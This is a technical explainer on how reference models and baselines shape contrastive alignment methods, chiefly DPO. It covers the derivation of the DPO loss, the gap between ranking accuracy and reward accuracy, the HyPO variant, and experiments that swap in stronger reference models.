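# How reference models and baselines shape what contrastive alignment methods learn

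## What do contrastive alignment methods compare?

Alignment methods aim to make a language model behave as its developers intend, for example by answering helpfully or by refusing to assist with a crime. Many are contrastive, meaning they learn from the difference between two things. One method raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. Another compares a model's internal state on honest text with its state on dishonest text. Changing what the examples of good behaviour are compared with can therefore change the result, even when the examples themselves stay the same.

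### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

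Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi$. They mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. If every token in a 100-token response has probability 0.5, the response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ and a log-probability of about −69. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a gap of 0.69 means one response is twice as likely as the other.

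Training by comparison usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to raise the log-probability of example answers. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this stage used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, and about a million for the later open recipe Tülu 3. SFT involves no rejected answers, but because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of some answers lowers the probability of others.

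The comparisons come next. In the classic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score $r(x, y)$, to predict those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

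$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives the second form. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal. It predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by 1, and 95% of the time when it leads by 3. To fit the reward model, developers minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Treating choices as noisy is reasonable because annotators often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite annotator agreement rates of only 68% and 72% in two early RLHF studies.

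The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding to both scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A labeller who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers therefore produces the same kind of record as one who picks the better of two good answers, so pairwise data cannot determine the absolute quality of either response.

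As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. We can treat this list as a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in activation space is a vector $w$ in that space, and the dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ lies along it. Lambert describes the common reward model design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the final hidden state into the score. The weights of that layer are a direction $w$. If two responses have final hidden states $h_w$ and $h_l$, the gap between their scores is $w \cdot (h_w - h_l)$, so the last step of a reward model measures the difference between two activations along a learned direction.

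### Four families that learn from a difference

Preference optimization trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. In its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the loss takes the policy's log-probability for each response and subtracts that of a frozen reference model. It then subtracts the result for the rejected response from the result for the preferred one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, and a reward model or automatic check scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage. A response with reward 0.6 becomes more likely in that update if the baseline is 0.4 and less likely if it is 0.8. Some algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline, while others use the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

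Steering vectors do not change the model's weights. To make one, a researcher runs the model on a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that should differ in one property, and subtracts the mean activation of one group from that of the other. The researcher then adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model generates text. Probes use similar data to detect a property, such as deception. A probe is a simple classifier, often a single direction and a threshold, trained on activations from two labelled classes.

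| Family | Favoured | Subtracted | Who chooses the subtracted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | The preferred response, relative to the reference model | The rejected response, relative to the reference model | The developer picks the reference; the labeller and the source of the responses settle which response is rejected |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward of a sampled response | The baseline, plus a penalty for distance from the reference | The developer, through the choice of algorithm, reference and penalty weight |
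| Steering vectors | Mean activation on texts with the property | Mean activation on texts without it | The researcher who assembles the contrast set |
| Probes | Activations labelled positive | Activations labelled negative | The researcher who collects and labels the cases |

"Subtracted" is a slightly loose term for probes. A trained classifier need not compute a difference of means, but the direction it finds still depends on which negative cases it had to separate from the positive ones. The methods in the two lower rows also share a weakness that has no exact counterpart in the training formulas. If the positive texts happen to be longer or more formal than the negative ones, the vector or probe can pick up that confound along with the intended property.

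### The KL penalty and its optimum

The penalty in reinforcement learning uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the reference is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the order matters and KL is not a distance in the strict sense.

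RLHF puts the trained policy first in the divergence. Lambert explains that this order makes the penalty large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that have very little under the reference. The penalty for dropping responses is smaller. If the policy stops producing one of the two equally likely responses, the divergence is only $\log 2$, about 0.69, whereas it would be infinite in the opposite order. In practice, developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference.

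The full objective is expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ (beta) is the weight on the penalty. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

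The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few steps. For a single prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into the minimization of

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and define

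$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize then equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, the best policy is $\pi^*$. It gives each response its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

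The optimal policy in this formula can depend heavily on the reference. In an example with three possible responses, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. With beta at 0.5, the optimal policy gives the third and best response a probability of 54%. If the reference instead gives the second response 0.3999 and the third 0.0001, with the same rewards and beta, the optimal policy gives the best response about 1%. If the reference gave that response a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy would too, for any finite reward.

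Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Their argument also explains why developers want a penalty. Without one, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of many acceptable answers. The formula describes an ideal, though, while real training adjusts a finite network for a limited time. Korbak and colleagues point out that the target distribution may lie outside what any such network can represent.

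Rearranging the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this cancellation. The remaining term, beta times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward.

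### Starting point, reference and sampling source

In the standard pipeline, training starts from the weights of an SFT model, a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference, and the same model is the sampling source, which writes the responses that people compare. Rafailov and colleagues set DPO up this way, using the SFT model that produced the preference data as the reference whenever they had access to it.

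Of these three roles, only the reference appears in the formula for the optimum. In theory, the starting point and the sampling source would not affect the result if training were unlimited and the data covered every possible response. Neither condition holds in practice. A short training run leaves the policy near its starting point, and the policy learns little about kinds of response that nobody sampled. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes, from theory and experiments, that the quality and coverage of the sampling distribution affect both the solutions available to DPO and how fast it converges.

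Different models often fill the three roles in ordinary training, even when nobody planned an experiment. In reinforcement learning, one model fills all three at the first step. After that, the changing policy supplies the samples while the reference usually stays fixed. In DPO, developers often reuse public preference data that another model generated. When the original SFT model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data.

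An experiment that changes two roles together cannot show which one mattered. For example, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) compares two ways of combining alignment with distillation. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and it tends to lose rare kinds of output. One pipeline distilled a 360-million-parameter model into a 135-million-parameter model and then aligned the small one. The other aligned the larger model first and then distilled it. Aligning first gave higher reward in the final small model, averaged over three runs, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Cha and Cho attribute the result to the reference model's coverage of possible outputs. But in each pipeline the model being aligned was also the starting point and the sampling source, and the two models differed in size.

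The paper's theory describes two mechanisms: a "sampling trap", in which the model seldom produces the rare behaviour, and a "learning trap", in which the reference keeps that behaviour's probability low. The comparison does not show how much each contributes, so it supports the practical advice about ordering better than it supports the explanation. A more direct test would start from the small model, draw responses from it, and replace only the reference with the larger model.

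Other studies come closer to that design. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) kept the SFT model they were training but tried two more capable models as the reference. *Pre-DPO* (2025) also uses a reference other than the SFT model, one that has already gone through preference training. In one of its experiments, which split the preference data into two halves, such a reference worked better on the half it had been trained on. The results of a study that varies only the reference may therefore still depend on the preference data it uses.

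*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) examines why online methods, which sample from the current policy during training, tend to outperform offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. One possible reason was that online data has better coverage. To test this, the experimenters saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained an offline algorithm on it, but the algorithm improved little. Coverage alone therefore does not explain the gap. The paper suggests that the order of sampling also matters, because an online policy learns from its own fresh responses at each stage of training.

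## How does the reference model enter Direct Preference Optimization?

DPO needs no separate reward model because Rafailov and colleagues substitute the reward formula derived from the KL-penalized optimum directly into the Bradley-Terry model. That formula includes the reference policy, so the loss does too, as one fixed number for each preference pair.

### Deriving the loss

In that formula, the reward is the optimal policy's implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Computing the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive for a language model. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, however:

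$$\begin{aligned} r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = {} & \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big] \\ & - \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Four log-probabilities remain, two from each model. Let $\Delta^*$ be the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under $\pi^*$, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same gap under the reference. The probability that a person picks $y_w$ is therefore

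$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^* - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The reward has dropped out. DPO replaces the unknown optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. Written out, the two gaps and the loss are

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x),$$

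$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big].$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy margin and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference margin. Because the reference is frozen, developers can compute every reference margin once, before training starts. The loss depends on the reference only through these margins, so two references with the same margins on the training pairs would give the same loss, even if one gives both responses a high probability and the other gives both a tiny one.

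The KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to whatever the policy generates. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO, by contrast, enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the policy during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the choice of reference does not limit the preferences DPO can represent. As long as the reference gives every response a positive probability, any given reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That policy depends on the reference.

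### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference margin is a constant, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, though both probabilities can fall. The weight, a number between 0 and 1, scales the update. It equals the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model with the implicit reward, that the rejected response would be preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

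The reference margin appears only in the weight, so the reference cannot reverse the update for any single pair, but it affects how much that pair counts relative to the others. When training starts from the reference, the two margins are equal and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however badly the reference ranks it. A pair's weight then shrinks as its policy margin rises above its reference margin.

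### When the implicit reward is right and the ranking is wrong

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta > \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy gives the preferred response the higher probability when $\Delta_\theta > 0$. If the reference margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, a policy can satisfy the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a pair has a reference margin of −5, so the reference model makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely as the preferred one. If training raises the policy margin to −1, the policy still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but the margin has improved by 4. With beta at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization (their default was 0.1), the implicit reward gap is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap gives the labelled choice an 88% probability,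 and the gradient weight drops to about 0.12.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed study of this gap. It distinguishes reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. It proves that a pair is ranked correctly only when its loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 0.079 in the example. When the policy margin reaches −1, the loss has fallen by more than 80%, from 0.693 to 0.127, but the ranking is still wrong.

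They also derived how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share $\alpha$ of people choose $y_w$, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and the optimal policy margin is

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Chen and colleagues compared this ideal with four open preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. On a validation set with several raters per pair, the models' ranking accuracy was 40–42%, while the ideal was 93–99% (the median over a range of betas). Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the models' accuracy to 53–54%, still close to chance.

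They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly. These runs all used one dataset, but other groups have seen the same pattern elsewhere. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that only about half of their training pairs were ranked correctly after DPO, measured by average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller beta brings the two accuracies closer together.

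Low ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is poor, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. Length distorts it, because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens and preferred responses tend to be longer. If each token contributes about −1, a preferred response that is five tokens longer has a reference margin of about −5, even when the two responses are equally good. The ranking also compares two particular responses, and the model may be very unlikely to generate either.

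### Premature satisfaction and HyPO

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, treat the shrinking weight as a defect. They call a reference pessimistic on a pair when its margin is negative. Premature satisfaction is their term for the gradient fading on such a pair once the policy beats the reference, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the reference was pessimistic on about 45% of the training pairs even when it had already been through preference training.

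Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))\big)\big].$$

(Another method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, is also abbreviated HyPO.) When the reference margin is zero or positive, HyPO is identical to DPO. When the margin is negative, HyPO replaces it with zero, as if the two responses were equally likely under the reference model. In the example, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes $0.5 \times (-1 - 0) = -0.5$, and the weight becomes about 0.62, five times DPO's. The table shows the same pair, with a reference margin of −5 and beta at 0.5, as its policy margin rises.

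| Policy margin | More likely response | DPO loss | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (start) | Rejected, by 148 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| −3 | Rejected, by 20 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| −1 | Rejected, by 2.7 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0 | Equal | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Preferred, by 7.4 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

From the first step, HyPO gives pessimistic pairs more weight relative to the rest of the dataset, and it also keeps pushing on them for longer.

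Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derived almost the same loss as HyPO by adding a constraint to the RLHF objective. The constraint forces the policy margin above a positive threshold on every training pair. The version of their method that needs no reward model applies a smooth lower bound to the reference margin. Its formula is algebraically identical to Yuan and colleagues' smooth variant of HyPO except for the threshold, which HyPO sets to zero by default.

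Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improves on DPO by 41.2% on average. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, starting from both a base model with supervised fine-tuning and the official instruction-tuned model. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges answers against its own or those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval gives both a raw win rate and a length-corrected one, so the four starting models yield twelve comparisons. The 41.2% is the mean of the twelve relative gains, and the average absolute gain is about 9 percentage points. The relative gain is largest where DPO scored lowest, at about 60% for the Mistral base model compared with 15% for the instruction-tuned Llama.

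The full recipe behind these headline results combines the one-line change with a stronger reference and an extra margin of 10 required on every pair. A separate comparison isolates the one-line change by giving both methods the same Llama-3-8B starting point, reference and settings. There, the length-corrected win rate rose from 24.3% with DPO to 28.8% with HyPO, and the raw win rate from 21.9% to 28.5%. The share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Across the four AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3, the one-line change alone accounts for a little over half of the full recipe's advantage.

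That comparison used a beta of 0.01, which complicates the explanation. At that beta, moving the example pair from −5 to −1 would lower its DPO weight only from 0.50 to 0.49. The weight would fall to 0.12 only after the margin improved by about 200. Margins over hundreds of tokens can be large, but the gradient must fade much less in most of this run than in the example. HyPO also gives pessimistic pairs extra weight from the start, which may explain more of the gain.

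HyPO also beat DPO on a second preference dataset and on two further models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Results on other skills were mixed. HyPO's average over six standard tests was higher than DPO's in three of the four main settings, but it scored lower on grade-school mathematics in three. For the Llama-3 base model, mathematics accuracy was 49.7% with HyPO and 54.7% with DPO.

### The case for keeping the reference on these pairs

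A negative policy margin can be optimal. By the formula for $\Delta^*$, the optimal margin in the example is positive only if more than 92% of people choose the preferred response. If 88% choose it, the optimal margin is −1, the point at which DPO's weight had fallen to 0.12. The small weight is appropriate in that case, because of every 100 labels on such a pair, 88 would push the margin up with a weight of 0.12 and 12 would push it down with a weight of 0.88, so the two forces would balance. HyPO would raise the margin to +4, because it treats the reference as indifferent between the two responses.

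Yang and colleagues accept that in RLHF an optimal policy can still rank the rejected response higher, as a correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. But they argue that DPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF on such pairs. The derivation does not support this, because the substitution into Bradley-Terry holds whether the optimal margin is positive or negative.

Most preference datasets contain a single label per pair, or only the majority's choice. With such data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy margin grows and never reaches a minimum. We cannot tell from this data whether 88% or 100% of people would agree with the label, so DPO's fading weight is only a rough substitute for a stopping point.

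When beta is 0.01 and the reference margin is −5, a majority of about 51% is enough to make the optimal margin positive. A small beta therefore weakens the argument for leaving such a pair misranked, just as it weakens premature satisfaction.

Label errors are a more practical reason for caution. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference disagrees with it, HyPO may amplify the error. In the example, HyPO would give a mislabelled pair a starting weight of 0.92, compared with 0.50 under DPO, and would keep training the model towards the worse answer. Such pairs could be common if annotators agree about 70% of the time, as in the early RLHF studies that Korbak and colleagues cite. The benchmark results may understate this problem. As Liu and colleagues note, GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges the benchmarks, so in the settings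 that used the original labels, the training labels and the final grades probably reflect many of the same preferences.

The strength of this objection depends on how often the reference is right when it disagrees with a label. Chen and colleagues found that reference models rank most common preference datasets poorly, and some of their disagreement with the labels must reflect response length. A negative reference margin is therefore weak evidence of a bad label. A very negative margin between responses of similar length might be stronger evidence, but HyPO treats both cases alike.

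Raising ranking accuracy does not reliably produce better answers. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too hard damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

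Giving hard pairs less weight can also beat DPO. *FocalPO* (2025) multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly, so training concentrates on pairs the model already gets right. This is not the exact opposite of HyPO, whose rule depends only on the reference margin. In the twelve comparisons by Yuan and colleagues, *FocalPO* scored higher than DPO in eleven but lower than HyPO in all twelve. Higher benchmark scores are therefore not enough to show that DPO's main problem was neglecting pessimistic pairs. A more direct test, which Yuan and colleagues did not run, would be to reverse a known share of the labels and compare DPO with HyPO on the pessimistic pairs.

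## Does a stronger reference model produce a better-trained model?

HyPO changes how the loss uses a given reference. Developers can also replace the reference, for example with a more capable model than the one they are training. A stronger reference sometimes improves the trained model, by up to four points in the most detailed study, and sometimes leaves it worse than it was before preference training.

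That study, by Liu and colleagues in July 2024, was the first sizable controlled one. It relied almost entirely on 7-billion-parameter models and one automatic benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, so its results may not hold for larger models or other measures of quality. The researchers trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback: a Mistral-7B model from the Zephyr project, an open recipe for chat models, and Tulu-2-7B, which derives from Llama 2. The scores are length-corrected win rates, in percent, against GPT-4's answers to about 800 prompts.

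### Tuning beta with the usual reference

Before swapping references, Liu and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference and varied beta. Mistral-7B scored 7.57 before preference training and 14.03 after DPO with beta at 0.1, the value the Zephyr and Tulu 2 projects had used. Its score peaked at 16.25 with beta at 0.01 and fell to 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu-2-7B started at 8.50 and peaked at 10.46 with beta at 0.02. At 0.01 it scored 7.86, less than before training, and at 0.005 it degenerated.

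As beta decreased, ranking accuracy kept rising even after the scores had started to fall. Mistral-7B ranked 43.5% of held-out pairs correctly before training. After training, it ranked 49.5% correctly with a beta of 0.1, 60.5% with 0.01, and 70.4% with 0.005.

In the same experiments, training with a small beta changed the probabilities of a few tokens enormously. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, and outputs became longer. DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to single tokens. This may be why a slightly smaller beta can ruin a model.

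Two other reward formulas that they tried in place of DPO's scored 12.84 and 13.63 on Mistral-7B at their best settings.

Tuning beta alone improved Mistral-7B by 2.2 points. Researchers who compare a new reference model with DPO at the conventional beta of 0.1 could therefore credit the reference model with a gain that a smaller beta would also have produced.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

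The swap experiments changed only the reference model, replacing it with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (Mistral-v0.2 below), which scores 20.55 on the benchmark, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table shows the results for each beta, with the best in each column in bold and a dash where there was no run.

| Beta | Mistral-7B, own SFT reference | Mistral-7B, Mistral-v0.2 | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B | Tulu-2-7B, own SFT reference | Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-v0.2 | Tulu-2-7B, Llama-3-70B |
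|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | **20.25** | 9.59 | – | **7.85** | **11.17** |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | **10.46** | – | – |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 17.18 | **15.37** | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

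Compared with its best result using its own SFT model as the reference, Mistral-7B scored four points higher with Mistral-v0.2 but slightly lower with the much stronger Llama-3-70B. Tulu-2-7B, by contrast, did best with Llama-3-70B and fell below its original score of 8.50 with Mistral-v0.2.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, the standard error on 800 prompts is about 1.3 points for a win rate of 16% and about 1.1 points for a win rate of 11%. The best beta in each column was also chosen on the same benchmark used for the final score. The 0.7-point gain for Tulu-2-7B with Llama-3-70B and the 0.9-point loss for Mistral-7B with the same reference could both be noise. The four-point gain for Mistral-7B is less likely to be noise, and so is the failure of Tulu-2-7B with Mistral-v0.2, where the model degenerated at three of the five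 betas.

The choice of reference should matter less as beta shrinks, because every pair's weight then approaches 0.5 whatever the reference is. The Mistral-7B columns roughly follow this prediction. The three references produce scores 8.6 points apart at a beta of 0.1 but only 1.8 points apart at 0.01. (The spread widens again at 0.005, where training was already going wrong.)

A smaller experiment also suggests that a reference's size is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained two other fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and averaged each model's scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The two models scored 68.87 and 68.41 with their own SFT models as references, 67.86 and 68.90 with a 70-billion-parameter reference, and 70.13 and 69.72 with a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already been through DPO. Kim and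 colleagues conclude that earlier preference training matters more than size. However, the last two references came from different developers, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

### Is it compatibility?

Liu and colleagues propose that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, probably through similar architecture or pretraining data. Mistral-7B and Mistral-v0.2 derive from the same base model, and Tulu-2-7B and Llama-3-70B both belong to the Llama family.

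This explanation is based on four combinations of model and reference, and the Llama half of it depends on the 0.7-point gain. The Llama models are also only loosely related, since Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2 and does not share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) with Llama 3. The experimenters call for better ways to measure similarity between models.

A reference model's architecture and pretraining can affect the DPO loss only by changing the reference's log-probability margins on the training pairs, so its compatibility with the trained model has to be a matter of those margins. The two models can use different tokenizers, because each can compute the log-probability of a whole response from its own tokens.

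Suppose a borrowed reference's margin is 50 above the starting policy's on one pair and 50 below it on another. With beta at 1, the first pair starts with a weight of almost exactly 1 and the second with almost exactly 0, so the second pair has almost no effect on training. With beta at 0.01, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. A closely related reference probably disagrees less with the starting model, so fewer pairs would start with weights near 0 or 1.

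This version of the compatibility explanation fits Mistral-7B with Llama-3-70B, the combination that did best at a beta of 0.01 and worst at a beta of 1. It does not fit Tulu-2-7B with Mistral-v0.2, which degenerated at small betas but not at large ones. Comparing each borrowed reference's margins with the starting model's would test this explanation. Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison, even though running DPO requires computing the margins.

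### Or is it imitation?

Mistral-7B's best score of 20.25 is just below the 20.55 of Mistral-v0.2, the reference used to train it. The policy may simply have learned to imitate the reference. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), which proposes a version of DPO that trains on selected tokens, similarly describes a larger or preference-trained reference as a source of knowledge distillation.

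The gradient weight shows how imitation could happen. With beta at 1, a pair whose policy margin is 5 below the reference margin has a weight of 0.993, and a pair 5 above it has a weight of 0.007. Training therefore raises each margin to roughly the reference's level and then almost stops. Kim and colleagues describe the reference margin as a lower bound that the trained model learns to exceed, but when beta is large, it is also close to a target.

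The best betas fit this explanation. For the two combinations in which a borrowed reference beat the SFT model, the best beta was 1, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 when the SFT model was its own reference. A higher beta holds the policy closer to the reference, which is more useful when the reference is better than the starting model.

Liu and colleagues also used the Mistral-7B model they had already trained with DPO, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the original SFT model. The best score was 16.75, again at a beta of 1, and the other four betas gave scores between 14.80 and 15.20. The new run ended close to its reference, as the run with Mistral-v0.2 did.

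The main evidence against imitation is that neither model scored close to Llama-3-70B's 34.40. But the margins on 64,000 fixed pairs of other models' responses convey only a little of what makes a 70-billion-parameter model good, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to reproduce the rest. A better test would be to train the policy only to match Mistral-v0.2's margins, without the human or GPT-4 labels. If that also produced a score near 20, the labels would have added little.

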